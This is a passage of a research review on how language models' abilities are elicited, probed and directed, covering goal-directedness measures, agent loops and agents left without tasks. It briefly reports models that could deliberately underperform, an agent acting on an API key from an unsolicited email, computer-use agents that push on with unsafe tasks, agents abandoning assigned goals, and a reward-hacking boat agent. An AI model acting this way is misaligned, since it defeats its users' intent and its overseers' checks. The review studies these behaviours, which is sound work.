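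Even a fully trained network can contain several methods for the same task. Zhong and others (2023) found networks that ran more than one procedure for modular addition in parallel, and Millière and Rathkopf point out that a cruder procedure could worsen the results of a better one. Nobody has shown how often this interference happens in large models doing ordinary work. It is the least well supported of the three factors and also the hardest to remove, since a clearer prompt or a longer answer might not affect it.

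### Elicitation

Elicitation is the search for the prompt, tools or training under which a model performs as well as it can. Lampinen's solved examples and the higher reasoning settings in Jiang and Zhai's tests were both forms of elicitation. What helps one model may do nothing for another, so there is no general method.

For example, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 7.7% of benchmark problems with standard prompts. When the researchers asked for brief answers, the larger models overtook the smaller ones. Giving every model the same prompt hid the larger models' ability here, even though it looks like a fair comparison.

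Changing the wording of a test can change which model scores higher. When Jiang and Zhai described their lines of people with "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1 scored 93.1% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.4%. When they described the same lines with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 fell to 70.9% and Qwen3.5-27B rose to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the "left" and "right" questions, although "yes" was correct for only half of them. Its drop therefore came at least partly from a tendency to answer "yes" that the new words triggered.

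Models sometimes don't show an ability because no request calls for it. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) collected 300 stories and pieces of practical advice from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. No supernatural event or unexplained coincidence solved the problem in any of these outputs. But when asked for examples of such solutions, the models supplied them in 80% to 87% of attempts. The study is small, one person judged every output, and listing miracles is easier than building a story around one. Still, someone who read only the 300 outputs might think the models had never been trained on fiction with miraculous rescues.

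### Internal states and answers

Researchers can also look for an ability inside the network, usually with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of a sentence, such as whether it is grammatical, from the network's internal activity. If the probe is right where the model's answers are wrong, the network holds information that its answers don't reflect.

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) used probes alongside both of Hu and Levy's methods. The study tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, two from the Llama family and one from Qwen, each before and after post-training. It used pairs of sentences in English, Chinese and German, some testing grammar and others testing meaning, as in "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture". On syntax, the probes scored 97%, while the models' answers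 to questions scored 56.1%, not far above guessing. Sentence probabilities gave results in between. To check that the probes weren't just relying on quirks of the sentences, the researchers retrained them on random numbers in place of the network's activity, and lowered the scores wherever that worked too.

Post-training hardly changed the probe scores, but it clearly improved the models' answers about grammar. It seems to have made existing knowledge easier to express. For questions about meaning, the gap between probe scores and answers changed little.

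He and colleagues suggest that probe scores could serve as a reliable measure of competence. This goes too far, because a probe learns from many labelled examples, while the model answering questions does not. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) had four models with 7 to 9 billion weights label requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need any reasoning, and whether they change something in the world, as booking a flight does. On 920 requests, probes got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. The models' own answers, after four solved examples, were right 54% to 69% of the time. But a classifier that used only the words of the request, without any model's internal data, scored 83% after training on the same 1,600 labelled requests as the probes. Much of the probes' lead over the models' answers probably comes from that training.

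The probes detected information beyond the wording of the requests. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, they scored about 60%, against 39% for the word-based classifier. Choo and colleagues accept that another prompt might get better answers from the models. They also did not test whether the models use the information the probes detected when they choose a tool.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced where information gets lost. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions followed, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%. Yet an internal probe rated the valid conclusion higher than the invalid one in 96% of comparisons. Part of the probe's accuracy came from how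 plausible the conclusion was by itself. But when the invalid conclusion only swapped the roles of the same words, the probe scored 92% with the premises and 59% without them.

Most of this information had reached the model's output probabilities. YES was always more probable than NO, but its lead was usually smaller when the conclusion was invalid. Ranking conclusions by the size of this lead put valid ones above invalid ones 89% of the time. The researchers therefore required a larger lead before counting an answer as YES. This adjustment alone, fitted on other forms of argument, raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy to a similar 81.4%, mainly by removing the bias towards YES. The examples had little effect on how well the model could tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Letting the model reason in writing raised accuracy to 90.2%, so the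 extra computation probably did help.

Larger models lost the bias but could still answer badly. The version with 4 billion weights scored 93.2%, but the version with 8 billion scored 84.8%, largely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Villuri and colleagues conclude that, at least in models of this size, most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did.

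A network can also contain information that does not improve its answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and tested four small models, one of them with and without written reasoning. Probes identified the corrupted chains almost perfectly but were near chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. Telling the model to check its work when a probe flagged an error ruined about as many right answers as it fixed wrong ones. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a network's state at the first step of reasoning predicts fairly well whether the reasoning will succeed, yet the model continues through several wrong steps. The paper treats the signal as a symptom of the error that does not affect what the model does next.

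A probe that finds the right information in a model is weaker evidence of ability than a prompt that works. Harding and Sharadin's definition of ability requires reliable success under some conditions, so a model that holds the information but can't use it under any conditions lacks the ability.

### Is "competence" unfalsifiable?

If a model's defenders can blame any failure on the prompt, the answer format or the reasoning budget, it seems that no result could count against the claim that the model has an ability, which would make the claim of little value.

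The linguist Roni Katzir (2023) avoids the problem by refusing to separate competence from performance in language models. As Hu and Levy read his argument, a person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, but a model's probabilities depend entirely on its weights and input text, so any failure must come from its competence, and more time and resources won't help. Reasoning models have since refuted the claim that more time and resources won't help. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 77.1% to 99.9% with extra reasoning alone.

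Anyone who blames a model's failure on an auxiliary factor should name the factor and predict what will happen when it is removed. Lampinen's explanation would have failed if the models had done just as badly with solved examples in the prompt. The explanation from Webb's group can be tested in the same way. If counting makes the shuffled-alphabet puzzles hard, a model with a program to count for it should solve them. If it still can't, their explanation is much weaker.

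Villuri and colleagues turned this into a diagnosis with three possible results. If the output probabilities rank the answers well, the model is only badly calibrated, and adjusting one number should fix it. If a probe can rank the answers but the output probabilities can't, the information is concealed and no such adjustment will help. If neither can rank them, neither method has anything to recover.

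They then found a case of the third kind. The same small model read a list of moves across a grid, such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", and had to say whether an ant following them would end at a given position. Every false position was the true end of some other path, so the model couldn't judge from the position alone. On paths of four to six moves, the output probabilities ranked true positions above false ones 54% of the time and the probe did so 58% of the time, both close to chance. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 59% and 70%, which suggests that the model had worked out part of the answer. This is evidence that the model can't follow the longer paths when it has to answer at once. It might be able to if it could write down each position.

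Jiang and Zhai define competence strictly, which makes claims of it easy to refute. A model is competent at putting things in order only if it answers correctly at every size and in every equivalent wording. GPT-5.4 doesn't meet this standard. With high reasoning effort and a line of 2,048 people, it answered 94.0% of the questions correctly in their original wording but only 65.0% after the researchers reworded them. The standard seems too strict, because most people would make mistakes with 2,048 names, and Chomsky introduced the concept of competence so that limits of memory would not count against what a person knows. Jiang and Zhai also say that failing their test doesn't show why a model failed.

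The objection does hold against the claim that a model would succeed under some unspecified conditions, which no finite set of tests can refute. But testers can refute the claim that a model succeeds with a particular prompt, set of tools and reasoning budget, and customers need to know whether it does.

### Measuring how fully a model uses its abilities

A model can have a clear task, a suitable prompt and plenty of room to reason, and still make poor use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure this. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. The measure applies only once somebody has set a goal, and it compares three scores, which they call returns:

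goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of abilities − random return)

Suppose a model is asked to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it builds one of 17 cm. A tower of two randomly picked blocks would average 15 cm, and a model that made full use of the same abilities would reach 18 cm. The model's score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67, so it achieved two thirds of the improvement over chance that its abilities allowed. A score of 1 means that the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

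A less able model could build the same tower and score higher. If 17 cm were the tallest tower it could build, it would score 1, because it had done everything it could.

The difficult part is finding out what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. A single reading of a 10 cm block was therefore off by about 1 cm, and the average of four readings by about half that. To learn how well a model could measure, the researchers gave it only the job of estimating one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always built its tower from the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. They used the average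 height of these towers as the return with full use of abilities.

The other tasks worked the same way. In one, the model was given the height of every block and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. Separate tests measured how many arrangements it could list, how accurately it could calculate the towers' heights, and how well it could pick the best arrangement. Another task required the model to build the towers move by move. One action in five went wrong at random, and the simulation sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

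Most of the eight models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, failed to use their full abilities on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The failure was clearest in measuring, where every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several readings, but went ahead without them and built poor towers.

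The score also distinguished having an ability from using it. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a given pair of towers almost perfectly when that was their only task. In the full task they did no better than the other models, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait.

Conversation length explains at most part of the shortfall. Larger tasks make for longer conversations, which models may handle badly, so the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation at least as long as the one for the full task. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves.

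Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring ability allowed.

The measure depends on the model seeing how the subtasks fit together. Otherwise, a failure of planning will look like a lack of goal-directedness. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always did see this, though on three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The measure also depends on the model doing its best on the subtasks. If it is careless there too, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and its goal-directedness score will be too high. A model may also hold back an ability on purpose, for instance because a poor result would serve some other goal.

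A model with a low score may still be pursuing goals. Post-training may have rewarded it for short answers and for finishing promptly, and both conflict with measuring a block ten times. Its behavior may be a compromise between the goal in the prompt and standards its developers set earlier. If so, a user who wants thorough work has to do more than name the goal. A general plea for effort isn't enough either, since encouragement has only a modest effect.

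### Newer tests

The models in those experiments are now old, and none of the results covers models that reason at length before acting. Everitt and colleagues tried some of these reasoning models, but the models kept making up the simulation's replies.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B on a task where it had to move one square at a time to a goal on a grid it could see in full. The model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. On the most maze-like grids of all sizes, the figure was 66.6%.

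The model may make a wrong move because it pursues the goal ineffectively or because it has a faulty picture of the grid. To separate these causes, the researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the network's internal activity. The reconstructed maps had about 70% to 75% of squares correct. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map reconstructed from its activity, which suggests that many of the mistakes came from a poor grasp of the layout. This figure needs some caution because two of the four directions are often equally good, so some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by luck. The researchers also couldn't reliably change the model's moves by editing its internal activity in the places where the probe read the map.

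Arghal and colleagues found a different problem when they added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The model could take the shortest path, and usually did. They suspect it sometimes went for the key because training had taught it to associate keys with progress in games, and the instruction to reach the goal didn't fully override this.

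Agents that operate a computer often show the opposite fault. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents on tasks that a sensible person would question or abandon, and found that they put the goal ahead of feasibility, safety or reliability in 80.8% of cases on average. OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview, one of the better agents, set out to do so in 73.3% of cases and carried it through in 43.3%. This is compatible with the results on blocks, since a model can measure too little and still go on to finish the tower. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, carried the task through only about a fifth of the time. They looked safer mostly because they couldn't finish what they had started.

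## What sets a model to work on one task rather than another?

Researchers who measure how fully a model uses its abilities must first give it a goal. In ordinary use, a model also needs input before it can work on a task, because its weights are only a file of numbers. A program has to feed text into the network and run the calculation, which leaves the weights unchanged and with no record of the text. Whether a model works on a lease or a chess game therefore depends on the text it receives and on how training shaped it to continue such text.

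### How context selects an ability

A base model continues whatever text it receives, and a likely continuation matches the text's quality as well as its subject. Chess makes this easy to measure. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The model never received the rules. It received each game only as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. Still, 99.8% of its moves were legal, and it scored 69.6% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win.

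Karvonen then began the games with 20 random moves, and the model's score fell to 16.7%. People who play like that are usually beginners, so the next move in such a game is likely to be bad. A probe that Karvonen had trained to tell strong players from weak ones classified 99.4% of the random openings as weak play.

To check this explanation, Karvonen averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 games between weak ones, then added the difference to the model's activity while it played. This raised its score after random openings from 16.7% to 43.2%, with no further training. In games with a normal start, it raised the score by less than three points. The random openings had evidently suppressed skill that the model had. This suppression may not explain the whole drop, since random moves also lead to strange positions, some of them already bad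 for the model.

In Karvonen's experiment, the model had to infer the players' strength from their moves. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that receives the players' ratings along with the position and predicts what a person of that strength would play. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating and finds the best move when given a high one. Probes for 172 features of a position, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, were right about 96% of the time at every rating. So at low ratings, the network still represented the threat but usually chose a move that didn't address it.

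Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move. They trained it only on activity from the highest rating. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 80.0%, so the network's activity at those ratings already contained the information needed for a good move. But each retrained layer worked only for the type of threat it was trained on, and the researchers had picked positions where the rating was known to matter. Maia-2 is not a language model, and nobody has yet shown that a chatbot asked to write like a novice works in the same way.

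Programmers see a version of this when a model completes their code. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* that one suspect operator in the existing code cut an early code model's success rate by more than half. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because a flaw in the existing code can break the program however good the completion is. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem by counting only errors in the new code. The model was 7 to 200 times more likely to make a given type of error if the existing code already contained one of that type. Errors in the existing code were far from the only cause, though. In about three-quarters of the cases where the model used an undefined name, the existing code did not contain that type of error.

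These code models are old, and the effect may be smaller in current ones. With a base model, the text before the gap works as an instruction, whether or not its writer meant it as one.

### Requests and standing instructions

After post-training, a model treats the user's message as a request, but that message is usually a small part of the text the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, assembles a prompt. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. System items carry the most weight, followed by the developer's, the user's, and the model's own earlier messages. Before the user types anything, the prompt already contains general instructions for the model, a description of every tool, the list of folders the agent may change, and rules on when to ask permission. It may also contain standing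 instructions that the user wrote weeks earlier. The user's current request comes after all of this. It might be to add a diagram to a project's README file, the document that introduces the code to newcomers.

By this point, a model that can translate German or discuss Greek drama is working as a programmer's assistant in one folder. Its weights have not changed, and different standing instructions would set it to work on a bank's help desk.

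### From a request to a series of actions

To get a diagram into the README, Codex runs a loop. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. Suppose the model returns a request to run a command that prints the README. The model can't run the command, so Codex runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. The prompt now includes the contents of the file, and the model may return a request for an edit. Codex makes the edit, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model once more.

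The loop may repeat hundreds of times. It stops when the model returns a message without a tool request, such as a note that the diagram is finished. Codex shows this message to the user and waits. If the user replies that the diagram is missing something (Bolin's example is a bike shed), the loop starts again with the whole history and the new complaint.

Codex resends that history with every call because the model retains nothing between calls. A long job can outgrow the amount of text the model can process at once, and Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. The task is recorded only in that text, so if the shorter version left out the bike shed, the model could not recover it from its weights.

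The model makes many choices within the loop. It reads the README before editing it, though nobody told it to, and it ends the run by sending a message without a tool request. But each of these choices is a step towards something the user asked for, and the developers chose the rule that such a message returns control to the user.

### Timers, events and memory files

*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began when the software detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes and sent the model a message saying only that. The agent then picked jobs from its built-in routines for checking the system and improving itself. Its developers had decided in advance that it could inspect things, write reports, build tools and do reversible maintenance, but could not publish anything, pay for anything or make destructive changes.

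A timer can start a model working even when there is no user. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks, using a timer called a "heartbeat" to wake each one at intervals. Each time an agent wakes, the software gives it text files that describe who it is and how it should act. The agent can rewrite these files, so it can leave work for the next time it wakes. The researchers first set the timer to five minutes, and the first agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up in the night and going back to sleep. They lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

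Agents also took on tasks from strangers. One agent, called sami, built a small game largely because a comment on a forum asked for one. Another, liv, received an unsolicited email containing an API key (a password that gives a program access to an online service) and ran a command with the key before checking who had sent it. Neither incident did serious harm. Both happened because text from a web page or an email enters the same prompt as the owner's instructions, and the model may treat it as a request. Developers try to prevent this by labelling the sources and training models to respect the labels.

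An agent can therefore work for weeks without new messages from the person responsible for it, and companies now sell agents that act unprompted. In *GenericAgent* and OpenLife, people installed the trigger, wrote the first version of the files and paid for the computing. After that, they did not have to assign each job. This leaves open the question of what an agent will do if nobody assigns it any job.

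### Eighteen runs without a task

In September 2025, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider tested this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, using six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and running each three times. The instructions included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Whenever an agent finished a response, the program called it again with its full history, and its last piece of text served as a private note to itself. Each run lasted ten of these cycles. The agents could store and search notes and send messages to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply.

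None of the 18 agents sat idle. Seven built projects. One of these, using OpenAI's o3, read about how ants follow each other's scent trails to food, then devised a search method in which simulated ants also leave a scent that warns others away. It wrote a program to test the method but could not run it, so it worked through the code by hand and found four mistakes. Four agents studied their own workings. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but began by reading its notes instead, and treated the failed prediction as a discovery. The other seven philosophized about their own nature. A Claude Opus 4.1 agent started from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after all its planks are replaced, and asked what made it the same agent from one cycle to the next.

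The choice depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 each built projects in all three of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three. Szeider attributes this to training, which may have given OpenAI's models a strong bias towards producing something finished. The settings also allowed little randomness in word choice, which makes the similarity between runs of the same model less surprising. But low randomness can't be the full explanation, because Grok 4 had its randomness set to zero and still did something different each time. With only three runs per model, it is hard to say more.

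These agents probably did have a task. The same instructions described each of them as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it must choose what to explore. A post-trained model tends to do what such a prompt describes. The o3 agent that studied ants wrote that its objective was to build a knowledge base "through continuous exploration", which repeats the prompt almost word for word.

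The operator's replies also steered some runs. The Gemini agent asked about its purpose and was told that the experiment was meant to show what emerges when an agent is free to follow its interests. It then chose "emergence" as its first subject. When the operator questioned what the Claude Opus agent had written about Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the agent dropped that topic and moved to scientific theories of consciousness.

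The agents' surroundings may matter as much as the prompt. They had a notebook and somebody to write to, and the prompt told them that they existed in cycles. Having little else to think about may be part of why they turned to philosophy, and testing them in a richer setting would help to show how much it mattered.

### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed 13 copies of Eko, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. A program sent the word "Begin", then a prompt to continue whenever the agent stopped. Every hour for 30 hours, the program reset the island and cleared the conversation but kept the agent's own files.

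Here the agents turned to their surroundings. They stacked cubes into towers, climbed hills and tried to beat their own height records. One spelled its name in cubes and set up ten more as bowling pins for the rock. It also tested whether a block flies higher when released mid-jump, and found that it does. Agents that started from identical conditions did quite different things. Agent 12 spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat, and never stepped onto a raised platform.

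Some agents also did nothing for a while. One built a spiral galaxy out of cubes, then wrote that it was resting and answered each prompt to continue with a single full stop. A reply like that would have ended the run in a program like Codex, but Eko kept prompting the agent, so it eventually went back to work.

As in Szeider's experiment, the setup encouraged activity. A file in each agent's folder described Eko as curious, easily bored and keen to explore. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without this file, but these agents still had an island full of movable objects, a list of commands and a program that prevented them from stopping.

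After the unassigned activity, the researchers set four tasks with measurable results, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, and the experienced agents generally did better than new ones. Their weights had not changed, so the improvement had to come from their notes. When the researchers deleted the notes on a particular technique, the agents got worse at the task that required it. An agent can evidently become more competent through activities it chooses itself, at least if competence belongs to the model and its files together.

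What it learns depends on chance, however. Agent 12 never recorded the jumping technique that the other twelve used to get onto platforms. Another agent learned something false about placing blocks, which, according to the project's website, *Is this Machine Playing?*, cut the number of towers it built to roughly a tenth. Someone who wanted an agent to build towers well would have noticed the problem in the first few hours.

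Cloos and colleagues argue that the behaviour has features of play, including rules the agents invented and goals they dropped easily. A cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, quoted in UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, was impressed but thought the paper had not shown that the models were playing. This disagreement matters little for the question of direction, because the agents picked activities that nobody had specified.

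### Free weeks in the AI Village

AI Digest, a research group that tracks what AI can do, has run the AI Village since April 2025. The Village's agents work on the real internet and can reach real people. Each agent has its own computer, and they all share a group chat. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an agent starts each session with a prompt containing its current goal, recent chat and its memory file. It takes one action at a time, and after 40 actions it decides what to add to the file. Staff usually set the goal, but every few weeks they let the agents choose. They also had to add an automatic reminder for idle agents, since some gave up early.

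One of these free weeks began on 16 February 2026. In a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026), staff invited every agent to pick something new and urged them not to sleep, wait or monitor. According to the page's summary, which was written by a model and may contain errors, most of the agents' work that week was about the Village itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays on how agents cooperate, and observed that nobody had read all of the first 51. The agents also assembled a time capsule of the Village's history, a timeline with 487 events, a handbook with more than 45 sections and a chart of who had worked with whom.

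The week before, the agents had been working on a goal set by staff, to get a park cleaned, and five people filled six large bags with litter. Two weeks are too few to show that assigned goals lead to more useful work. Some agents spent the free week on things outsiders might want, such as templates for organising clean-ups. Assigned goals can also go badly. In September 2025 staff asked for an experiment on human subjects, and AI Digest records that the agents collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, then found they had never set up the conditions they meant to compare.

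Nor were the free weeks entirely free of human direction. In December 2025 the agents first used their freedom to write elaborate reports on computer bugs, as AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) recounts, until one of the project's creators pointed out that most of the bugs were their own mistakes. They then went on to build other tools. Training can pull in the opposite direction and override a goal that people have set. GPT-5 and o3 were notorious for abandoning assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks, according to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

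### Whose tasks were they?

A sceptic could argue that none of these agents directed itself, because people wrote the prompt, built the loop and supplied the tools. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) makes the milder point that an agent which comes up with its own goals still works within its implementation and system prompt, even if the prompt's instruction is as vague as to pursue long-term creative impact.

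That is true, but it doesn't show that the agents chose nothing. A new employee told to "find something useful to do" also works within limits someone else set, and still decides how to spend the morning. Nobody told the o3 agent to study ants or Eko to go bowling. In that sense the models generated tasks without difficulty.

The employee, though, can find out what would be useful. Customers complain, a colleague is overworked, the stockroom is a mess, and someone will object if the employee ignores all of this. Szeider's agents and the Eko agents had no such cues. Nobody was waiting for their results, so they could not let anyone down. The Village agents could have looked for people who needed something, and a few did, but the invitation to do whatever they liked gave them no reason to.

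OpenLife is the exception, because its designers gave the agents a need of their own. Every model call cost money, the starting balance was $600, and an agent that ran out would stop permanently. At first the agents mostly responded to messages. The standard prompt called each agent a personal assistant with no independent goals until late April, when the researchers rewrote it to describe the agent as artificial life in the real world. They also changed the labels in its transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". The share of messages that agents sent when nobody had written to them in the previous 15 minutes then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues think the rewriting probably caused much of the increase, but they changed other things during the same period and can't separate the effects. If they are right, the agents' tendency to start work without being asked depended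 partly on the prompt.

Even with more activity, none of the agents earned enough to cover its costs. They wrote essays, and one composed more than a thousand pieces of music, but from 9 May the researchers paid them an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger bought sami's book of essays for $5. The low earnings were partly due to the many sites that require a phone number or a test that only people are supposed to pass. But Masumori and colleagues also found that a model able to solve a problem it was given was much weaker at finding the problems whose solution would have kept it running. They suggest adding a separate layer to the agent that only chooses concrete tasks and passes them to the part that is good at solving them.

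## Why would a system as able as a person still need instructions?

Suppose the firm with the German lease hires an experienced legal translator instead of using a model. On the first morning, the translator could translate any document in the building but doesn't know which one the firm wants, who will read it, how many hours to spend on it, or whether a confidential lease may go to an outside colleague for checking. The translator hasn't learned these things from years of practice because they are specific to the firm.

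A model as able as the translator also needs to be told what the translation is for. Suppose two clients send it the same lease with the same words, "put this into English". One is going to court and needs every legal term to be exact, while the other only wants to know whether the flat allows dogs. With only the request and its own skill to go on, the model has no reason to treat them differently, so whatever it produces will suit one better than the other. Greater skill would improve the legal text or the summary, but it wouldn't show which client wants which. The model could send both versions, but then each client would have to choose between them.

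*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples from database work. Even someone with a perfect command of the database language can't count the "quick pit stops" in a set of racing records until they are told how many seconds is quick. Nor can they tell from that skill which countries to include in a report on the Middle East, because people differ over which ones belong.

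### Incomplete contracts

Employers have always had this problem with people, and economists and legal scholars have studied it for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that research to machines. A complete contract would set the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation, but writing one is routinely impossible. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably didn't mean that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. People can't foresee everything that might matter, and writing down even what they can foresee may cost more than it is worth. Some conditions are also too hard to describe clearly, or too hard for a court to check.

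Designers face the same limits when they write a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to keep circling to hit the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that gaps like this are routine and largely unavoidable, even for careful designers. Prompts have gaps for the same reasons, and they are usually much shorter than contracts.

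Adding more detail to instructions can even make the results worse. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may work better. Similarly, if a user gives an agent exact targets for speed but only a vague request for quality, the agent could favor speed at the expense of quality.

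Contracts between people mostly work even though they leave things out, because the parties share a background of law and custom. Suppose a firm pays someone for each box they carry across a room, and there is a vase in the way. Nobody has mentioned vases, but the carrier walks around it. People who break things may have to pay for them, lose future work or feel ashamed, and the carrier knows this without being an expert in carrying boxes. A robot whose only reward is for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

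Current language models have learned much about such customs from text, so a user probably doesn't need to tell one to spare the vase. But custom doesn't settle every case. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, the carrier should perhaps knock the vase over to save time, unless it is sacred to those patients. General knowledge of what people want is enough when nearly everyone would want the same thing, but it helps much less when people differ, as the two clients with the lease do.

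### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a helper that doesn't know what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the version that much later work builds on. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. Because the machine does well only when the person does, it has a reason to learn θ.

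In their example, a machine helps someone make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the machine watches, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.51, so the person likes paperclips slightly more. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. But if the machine starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely and sees two paperclips, it can infer only that θ is above 0.5. Its best estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the machine infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own two items and gains 4.1 on the machine's. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason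 to learn, even though nobody told them to. A spoken instruction would serve the same purpose as the choice of items, since it is also evidence about θ.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in a setting based on Minecraft. A person builds a house from one of more than 10^400 possible plans, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. A standard learning algorithm easily built houses when it knew the plan. When it didn't, the plain version contributed nothing useful and the best version built about 7% of the house. This was partly a weakness of the algorithm. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place very few.

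Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant that predicts the plan separately from choosing its next action. Working with a simulated person, it built about 27% of the house and cut the person's own building actions from 200 to 158. It also learned from corrections. When it built some walls too high and the person removed one block, the assistant removed the other extra blocks. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human player.

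How much an assistant needs to know about the plan depends on the job. It can dig a foundation after watching the person mark the outline, but it needs specific information to add the final decorations.

### When is it worth asking?

A helper that is unsure what someone wants can act on its best guess or ask. Suppose the request to put the lease into English could mean a full legal translation or a short summary. The right version is worth 10 to the client, and the wrong one is worth −5 because the client loses time or relies on the wrong text. Asking subtracts 1 for the interruption and the wait.

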